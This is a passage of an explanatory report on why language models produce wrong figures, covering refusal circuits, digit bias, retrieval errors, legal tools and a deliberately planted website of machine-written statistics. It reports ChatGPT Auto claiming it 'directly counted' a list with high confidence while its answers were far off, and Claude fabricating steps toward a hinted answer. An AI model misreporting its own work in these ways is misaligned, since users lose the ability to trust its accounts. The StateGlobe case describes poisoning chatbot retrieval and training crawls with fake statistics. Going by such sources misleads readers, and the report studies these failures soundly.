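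Changing the features changed the answers, which is evidence that the features help cause them. The evidence is incomplete, though. The changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

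Other studies have found similar signals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported internal directions that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these directions made a model refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested the idea on twelve newer models with 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a simple program could tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal values at the end of the question, before the answer began.

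Only one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, tended to refuse questions without being told to. In an experiment on a smaller set of names, Brzezinka adjusted the familiarity signal at a single point in that model. This raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered it from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. These large changes are evidence that the signal affects refusal, which a correlation alone could not establish.

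A model can also carry the signal without using it. Qwen3-14B's internal values separated real names from invented ones, but the model answered questions about obscure people anyway. Even for the most viewed tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct. A developer apparently has to train a model to refuse when a name is unfamiliar, even if the model's internal values already distinguish such names.

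Refusals can also depend on cues that have little to do with which facts a model has stored. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mentioned a year. On earlier events it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. The model had probably learned to refuse when a question mentioned a recent date, which would not stop it from inventing a figure for an earlier event.

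A model that is made to start refusing a question may still answer it. When Kazei altered the internal values of Qwen3-1.7B, the model's replies to questions it had got wrong began like refusals, but only about a third of them declined to answer, and the rest went on to give an answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In ten models, the parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to prevent an answer. The models answered about 30% of unanswerable questions, and moderately strengthening the later parts cut this to 20%. It also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to about 42%.

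A separate program that read the activity of these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. The models therefore contained information about when to abstain that their answers did not fully reflect. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results do not explain why a model gives the wrong figure for a total that exists.

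### Some digits are more common than others

A model that answers without recalling the number still has to produce digits. It may favour those that are common in its training text.

In many collections of real numbers, such as populations and economic records, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

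By this formula, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote small digits too often. For Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in an answer was even more likely to be small.

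The researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons (small processing units in the model) that most strongly favoured the digit 1. When Mistral-7B then found roots to the nearest whole number, the share of 1s in its output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. This shows that those neurons helped cause the excess of 1s.

It is weaker evidence that they caused many wrong answers. Across four models and four kinds of problem, the change corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, but it also made some right answers wrong. The net change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points.

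The experiment also does not establish that the training text created the bias. The pattern in the neurons closely matched the frequency of digits in the text, with a correlation of 0.949, but this compares only ten digits. The paper claims "causal evidence" in its summary that the bias passes from text to model, but acknowledges in its limitations section that proof would require controlled changes to the training.

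These findings concern arithmetic, and recall may work differently. The skew is harmful in arithmetic because the right answers in the test did not share it, but many real totals do. The best guess for the first digit of an unknown total is usually 1, so a digit bias could influence which made-up number a model produces without making the guess any worse.

The bias would make invented figures look slightly more consistent. Two guesses whose first digits follow Benford's law will match on that digit about 17% of the time, compared with 11% if all nine digits are equally likely.

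### Round numbers and split numbers

People round numbers when they write, so a model's training data may contain the rounded version more often than the exact one. For example, when Rishi Sunak promised to review "2,400" EU laws, news stories repeated that figure rather than the official 2,417. A model that outputs 2,400 may have learned it from those stories, or it may have learned 2,417 and rounded it.

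Rounding in the training text is a plausible source of slightly wrong figures, but the example does not prove that it causes errors in any model. Researchers could check whether wrong answers end in zeros more often than the correct answers do, but that would show only a correlation. To show a cause, they would have to train similar models on text with different amounts of rounding. Rounding also cannot explain figures like the three exact birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Adam Kalai.

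The way a model splits numbers into tokens could produce larger errors. Suppose a model has learned the figure 12840 and groups digits in threes from the left, which gives the tokens "128" and "40". If it writes "128" and then "4", the result is 1284, a tenth of the right value. A model that writes one digit per token can also stop a digit early, and it has more chances to go wrong because it chooses five tokens instead of two.

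The WorldBench reply that was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten fits this explanation, but a single case could have other causes, such as confused units. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and Strouse on how tokens affect arithmetic, but that is again a different task from recall. A convincing test would be to train two models on the same text, changing only how they split numbers, and compare their errors on the same factual questions.

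### The right number for something else

A wrong figure may be a correct one that belongs to a different subject, year or definition. In FactNet, for example, many of GPT-4o's errors came from confusing similar names or swapping one date in a person's life for another. Several of the 2023 models in WorldBench gave country statistics that were closest to the figures for 2021. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures for GDP growth looked like a blend of first estimates and later revisions.

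These patterns are correlations. The researchers found that wrong answers matched or came close to other true values, but they did not observe how the model produced them. A match is more convincing when it is less likely to happen by chance. For example, the British government has published nine different exact totals for its list of retained EU law. A random four-digit guess would match one of them about once in 1,000 attempts, so a model that answers 4,994 has almost certainly learned the total from September 2023. A wrong year of birth that matches a sibling's is much weaker evidence, because only a few years are plausible.

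Lindsey and colleagues provide causal evidence that a mix-up inside a model can have this effect. Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If a model confuses two trades or two years in a similar way, it could give the correct figure for the wrong trade or year. But the researchers caused this swap themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such swaps happen naturally, and it involved cities instead of numbers.

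A mix-up between definitions may explain one user's complaint about GPT-5. In September 2025, the news site Futurism reported that a Reddit user had asked for the gross domestic product (GDP) of various countries and received some figures that were double the real ones. GPT-5 put Poland's GDP at more than $2 trillion, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure was about $979 billion.

The IMF figure is Poland's output converted into dollars at market exchange rates. Economists also measure GDP at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. Since a dollar buys more in Poland than in the United States, this gives a higher figure for Poland. GPT-5 may therefore have given the correct purchasing-power figure. Futurism compared the answer only with the market-rate figure, so confirming this would require the IMF's purchasing-power figure for the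 same year.

The other countries in the conversation would be a further check. Purchasing-power figures are much higher than market-rate figures for countries with low prices, but not for expensive countries such as Switzerland. If GPT-5 had doubled Switzerland's GDP too, the error would need another explanation.

Futurism suggested that GPT-5 had picked up recent boasts by Poland's president that the economy had passed $1 trillion. That could explain an answer slightly above $1 trillion, but not one above $2 trillion. The user noticed the problem only because some of the figures seemed far too high.

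### A number in the question

The wrong figure can also come from the user. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI search tools 40 questions, a few of which contained deliberate mistakes. One of these, quoted by Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?*, was "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" Isas are British tax-free savings and investment accounts, and the annual allowance was £20,000.

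ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing £25,000, which could have led a user to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. This question was a poor guide to overall performance. Meta AI caught the mistake but had the lowest score on the full test, 55%, while Copilot missed it and scored 68%.

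This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. Which? reports one answer per tool, and it reports no test in which the question gave the right figure or left the figure out. The tools could also search the web, so part of the problem may have been that they didn't look up the allowance.

A researcher could measure the effect of a planted figure by asking the model for the allowance many times, choosing at random whether to mention £15,000, £25,000 or no amount first. If the answers moved towards the figure mentioned, that would show that mentioning it caused the shift. Psychologists call this effect anchoring when it happens in people.

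Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some evidence that a number in the prompt can affect a model's working. Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that led to the hinted figure. The calculation then appeared to support the number, although the number had come first. A user who asks "There are about 1,300 rules on X, aren't there?" could get a similar justification, but the maths example does not show how often that happens with facts.

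The Isa question also differs from a request for a number because it asked for investment advice and took the allowance for granted. ChatGPT may have stored the £20,000 limit but not compared it with the figure in the question. Which? could have tested this by opening a new chat, switching off web search and asking for the annual Isa allowance. A reply of £20,000 would have meant the model could recall the limit but had failed to check the question against it.

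## Does a search engine or a database give the model the right number?

A chatbot that looks up a figure does not have to depend on what it learned in training. The near-perfect scores of models with a search tool on SimpleQA Verified show that this works very well for single, well-documented facts. A count is harder to look up than a name or a date, because the chatbot has to find the right list, read all of it and count the entries. A mistake at any step gives a wrong number with a real source cited for it.

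### Eight chatbots and one list of companies

*Your AI Can’t Count*, an unsigned blog post of 20 March 2026, describes a small informal test of this. Its author asked eight AI products how many subsidiaries General Electric, which now operates as GE Aerospace, lists in Exhibit 21 of its 10-K for the 2024 financial year. A 10-K is the annual report that a US-listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Exhibit 21 is its list of subsidiaries. Unlike most questions about "regulations", this one has a single right answer, because it specifies the document, the year and the thing to count.

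The author counted 80 companies, and the filing confirms it. GE Aerospace lists 44, repeats the column headings, and lists 36 more. These were the replies:

| Product | Answer | What it did, according to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 228 | Consulted at least seven sources, including SEC documents |
| ChatGPT Auto (three runs) | 149, 154, 127 | Searched the web and pieced together secondary sources |
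| DeepSeek | 84 | Opened the exhibit and named real companies from it |
| Kimi | 82 | Took the total from Billiver, a website that tracks filings |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 80 | Opened the exhibit and counted the rows with code |
| Google AI Mode | 14 | Cited the SEC's website but found only part of the list |
| Gemini | declined | Explained how to find the list |
| Claude | declined | Could not open the right year's exhibit, and said so |

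Of the ten replies, one was exactly right, seven were wrong and two were refusals. With a tolerance of 5%, the answers 82 and 84 would also count as correct.

This is far too little evidence to rank the products. The author asked one question about one company, and asked most of the products only once. ChatGPT Auto's three answers show how much the result can change between tries, so ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking might not get 80 every time. The post also blames some errors on how particular models process long texts, but these explanations are guesses because the author did not examine the inside of any model.

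The test is more useful as an example of how a lookup can go wrong. According to the post, ChatGPT Auto said its answers were based on "direct counting" of the entities in Exhibit 21, with "high confidence" in two runs and "fair confidence" in the third. The correct count was 80, and its answers were off by 47 to 74 companies, so it more likely never counted the list than counted it very badly. A reader who saw only one of these replies would have been misled by its precise number, stated method and confidence rating.

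The answer 80 is correct only for the question as worded. Exhibit 22 of the same filing lists three companies that General Electric wholly owns but that are not in Exhibit 21, including GE Capital Funding, LLC. US rules let companies leave minor subsidiaries off the Exhibit 21 list. If someone asked how many subsidiaries GE Aerospace has, "80" would therefore be too low by at least three. Two of the 80 are only partly owned, at 51% and 63%, so a count of the wholly owned subsidiaries on the list would be lower.

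### Where a lookup can fail

A chatbot first has to reach the right source. Claude tried the SEC's database but hit the site's limit on requests per visitor. It used the previous year's exhibit instead, pointed out that the newer list would be shorter, and declined to give a total. Other chatbots instead used websites that summarise filings.

The model must then choose the right year. General Electric's *Form 10-K* records that the company separated from its healthcare business in January 2023 and from its energy business, GE Vernova, in April 2024. According to the blog post, the list for 2023 still had about 200 entries. A chatbot could open that list on the SEC's website, count the entries correctly, and still be wrong by about 120. Its reply would link to a real General Electric filing, so a hurried reader might well accept the number.

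The model then needs the whole list. Google AI Mode named real companies but stopped at 14, possibly in part because of how retrieval usually works. Software splits a long document into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question, picks the passages whose numbers are most similar, and gives only those to the model. This works well when the answer is in one sentence, but it can miss most of a list. Suppose a register of 1,312 rules is split into passages of ten rules each. If the software passes on the 20 best matches, the model gets at most 200 rules, and those passages may not show that another 1,112 exist.

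When sources disagree, the chatbot has to reconcile them. The blog post suggests that Perplexity reached 228 by combining lists from different years. But the 2023 and 2024 lists have about 280 entries in total, so Perplexity would have had to remove about 50 duplicates and still miss the rest of the problem, which is possible but unproven. Kimi found both the SEC filing and Billiver's total of 82, and used the total. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking found the filing, the total of 82 and a page with the older list of about 200, and used the filing.

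A model can have the right document and still miscount, as DeepSeek did when its answer was off by four. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking avoided this by writing a short Python program to count the rows. Such a program can still be wrong if its instructions are wrong. The exhibit has two sets of column headings, and a program that counted each set as a company would return 82. Billiver's figure is also 82, though nothing shows that Billiver made this mistake.

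Code makes only the last step reliable. If a chatbot runs a correct program on the list for 2023, it gets an exact count of the wrong list. The risk of an error also grows with each step. If each of the five steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, all five go right 95% of the time.

*Your AI Can’t Count* recommends asking a question twice, and says that if the numbers differ, neither came from the document. That claim is too strong, because DeepSeek read the document and miscounted it, and on another day it might have said 83, or even 80. Matching answers are a bigger problem for anyone using this check. As long as Billiver's page shows 82, a chatbot that copies from it will probably say 82 every time, so matching answers from a chatbot that searches may only mean that it keeps finding the same page.

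### Why counting a body of law is harder than looking up one rule

Looking up a rule requires a search to find one passage, but counting the rules requires it to find all of them. Suppose a search finds any given rule 95% of the time. If there are 80 relevant rules and the misses are independent, it will find all 80 less than 2% of the time. At 99%, it will still find all 80 only about 45% of the time. The count would usually be only slightly low, which is good enough for a rough estimate but not for a reply that gives an exact number.

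Including rules that don't apply can cause much larger errors. Suppose a body of law has 10,000 rules, 100 of which apply to bakeries, and a model correctly judges whether a rule applies 99% of the time. It would find 99 of the 100 bakery rules, but it would also wrongly include 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99. Its total would be 198, almost double the true number, because irrelevant rules far outnumber relevant ones, as they do for almost any narrow trade.

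A count is also harder to check than a description of a single rule. A reader can check the description by opening the rule, but checking a count means looking for rules that are missing from the list. The British officials who counted retained EU law had the same difficulty, and at first they missed more than half of it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains the added problems with legal text. Retrieval software mostly looks for text that resembles the question, but the relevance of a legal text also depends on where and when it applies. A repealed rule or one from another state may match the question word for word, and passages that only look relevant make a model's answers worse. A special rule may also override a general one. If the model saw the general rule far more often in training, it may follow that rule even after retrieving a document that contains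 the special one. When the model is asked for a count, each such mistake adds or removes an entry, and the error can't be seen from the total.

### Legal research tools with a database behind them

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested whether a specialised database solves the problem in three products for lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve documents from large legal collections before a language model writes the answer. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that this design "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the Westlaw product.

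The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions by hand and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a study to fit the results. They also asked GPT-4 the questions without giving it a legal database, and people checked the replies. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals, true answers that did not address the question, and factual claims without a citation as incomplete.

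By these rules, Kimi's answer of 82 subsidiaries would be a hallucination because it is false, even though the page Kimi cited gives that figure. Gemini's "I do not know" would be incomplete. A chatbot that answered 80 but cited the previous year's filing would also be hallucinating, because that filing does not support the number.

Magesh and colleagues report that the three legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, and that Westlaw's tool did so nearly twice as often as the other two. They also report the accuracy of two of the tools and the share of incomplete answers for the third. The table gives these figures, and its remaining entries are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

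| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is about as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, a lawyer had little more reason to trust it than a complete answer from Westlaw's tool, as the last column shows.

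Even with access to legal databases, the tools made errors that resembled those models make from memory. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. When a user's question to Ask Practical Law AI wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, the tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

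Retrieval did help, as all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Earlier research found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions, but those questions were different, so the range does not measure how much retrieval helped. The researchers who tested the three tools designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so a lawyer asking ordinary questions would probably have seen fewer errors.

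These tools were 2024 products with much weaker models than those of late 2026, so the percentages should not be quoted as current. Newer models should be better at reading and comparing what they retrieve, but the right legal text is hard to find for reasons that have to do with the law, and a better model does not remove them. The study also did not test whether the tools could count rules.

### Financial filings and public statistics

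For financial documents, *Your AI Can't Count* cites FinanceBench, a test by the company Patronus AI with 150 questions about SEC filings. The post reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, failed on 81% of the questions when it had a retrieval system. It then gives the accuracy as about 19% without retrieval and 56% with basic retrieval. These figures conflict, because a system that fails on 81% of questions is right on 19%. The 19% therefore seems to be a result with retrieval that the post mislabeled, and the 56% must come from some other setup.

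When a model finds a number in a document, what the number refers to has to be inferred from the surrounding text, whereas a statistical database stores each figure with its place, date, unit and source. Google's Data Commons is a large, free database of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. In September 2024, Google released DataGemma, a pair of experimental open-weight models designed to use Data Commons.

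Google tried two methods. In the first, it trained the model to write a short query to Data Commons beside every statistic in its answer. For example, if the model writes that a state has 39 million people, it also writes a question asking for that state's population, and software fetches the official figure and shows it with the model's own. Because the model queries every statistic, it doesn't have to detect which of its figures are guesses. In the second, the system turns the user's question into queries, fetches the matching tables, and gives them to a model, which writes the answer.

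On about 100 questions, the first method raised the share of correct statistics from 5–17% to about 58%. With the second method, the model quoted figures from the tables correctly about 99% of the time, but drew wrong conclusions from them in 6% to 20% of cases. The bigger limit was that the system found relevant tables for fewer than a third of the questions. These results are for small models from 2024, tested by the company that made them.

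In September 2025 Google released a Data Commons server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. Any model that supports the standard can query the statistics without special training, so models stronger than DataGemma can now use them.

If the database holds the figure, the model no longer has to find and add up hundreds of entries, but it still has to pick the right series. For example, Poland's GDP is published both at market exchange rates and at purchasing-power parity, and a model that picks the wrong one will accurately quote a figure that doesn't answer the question. A database also can't supply a total that no statistical office has compiled, and probably none has counted the rules that apply to bakeries.

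### A website of invented statistics

The sources discussed so far have been genuine, though sometimes old or misread. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, put a website of machine-written statistics online to see what AI systems would do with it. Peec AI helps companies appear in chatbots' answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that websites can influence those answers.

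The site, StateGlobe, imitates a professional statistics portal. Yesilyurt explains in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* that a program combined 300 topics, such as how companies divide their marketing budgets, with 200 countries. For each combination, a small OpenAI model wrote five "key statistics" and some analysis, which nobody checked. Generating all 60,000 pages took less than half an hour and cost under $10.

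Seven months later, *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reported that the figures had appeared in an academic article, an Indian business publication, a report by a Canadian community of influencers, and an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group. More than 330 other websites, including those of Shopify and DHL, linked to StateGlobe. In the previous 30 days, ChatGPT had opened StateGlobe's pages about 72,000 times while answering questions.

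A chatbot may open several pages and use only one, so visits by people are better evidence that it cited a page. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Yesilyurt's records attribute more than 10,000 visits since March to ChatGPT, which suggests that many replies included a link that people clicked. Neither the count of pages opened nor the count of visits measures how many replies repeated an invented figure. The Qatari analysts and the academic authors may have found the site through Google rather than ChatGPT, since Google had also indexed nearly all of it within a week.

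Google later demoted the site. After two updates to its search engine, most pages appeared in results only five to 20 times each, while ChatGPT kept opening them. Search companies have spent decades learning to detect mass-produced pages, and Cornelißen concludes that chatbots get little of this protection when they do research. That may be true of ChatGPT, but Yesilyurt did not study Perplexity, Gemini or Google's own AI summaries.

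The site's home page carried a notice that the content was AI-generated, but Yesilyurt deliberately encoded it so that people could read it in a browser and OpenAI's crawlers could not. ChatGPT therefore had less reason to be suspicious than a person who visited the home page. This doesn't make the setup unrealistic, since few authors of real junk websites post a warning at all.

The measurements also call for caution because they come from Yesilyurt's own accounts and tools, and outsiders cannot check them. Descriptions of the site differ too. In March it had 60,000 pages, written by the small model GPT-4.1 nano for less than $10. By October Yesilyurt was describing 50,000 statistics, all deliberately false, and Cornelißen says the model was GPT-4.1 and the cost about $50. Some of the extra money may have paid for 15,000 articles that Yesilyurt added later. But 60,000 pages with five statistics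 each would make 300,000 statistics, so the size of the site depends on what is counted. The original instructions also asked the model for projections based on industry trends, not for falsehoods, and a few of the figures may be roughly right by luck.

Yesilyurt also did not plant false figures on subjects with a well-known official statistic and check which number ChatGPT gave. Hardly anyone publishes marketing budgets for 200 countries, so for many questions StateGlobe may have been the only page with a number. A chatbot that searched for the number of rules on an obscure trade could also find only one page with a number.

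A figure can also enter a model's memory this way. OpenAI's GPTBot, a crawler that collects pages for possible use in training, made more than 29,000 requests to the site in its first 12 hours. Yesilyurt confirmed that the requests came from OpenAI's published internet addresses. It is not known whether any of the figures ended up in a later model.

StateGlobe's numbers began as a language model's guesses. Once they were on a web page, ChatGPT could retrieve them and cite the page with a link, and its replies would match their source. Yesilyurt has called this process "citation laundering", because the false figure looks more trustworthy each time someone repeats it. Checking a second source also becomes less useful, since a bank's research note and an academic article may agree on a figure because both took it from the same page of made-up numbers.
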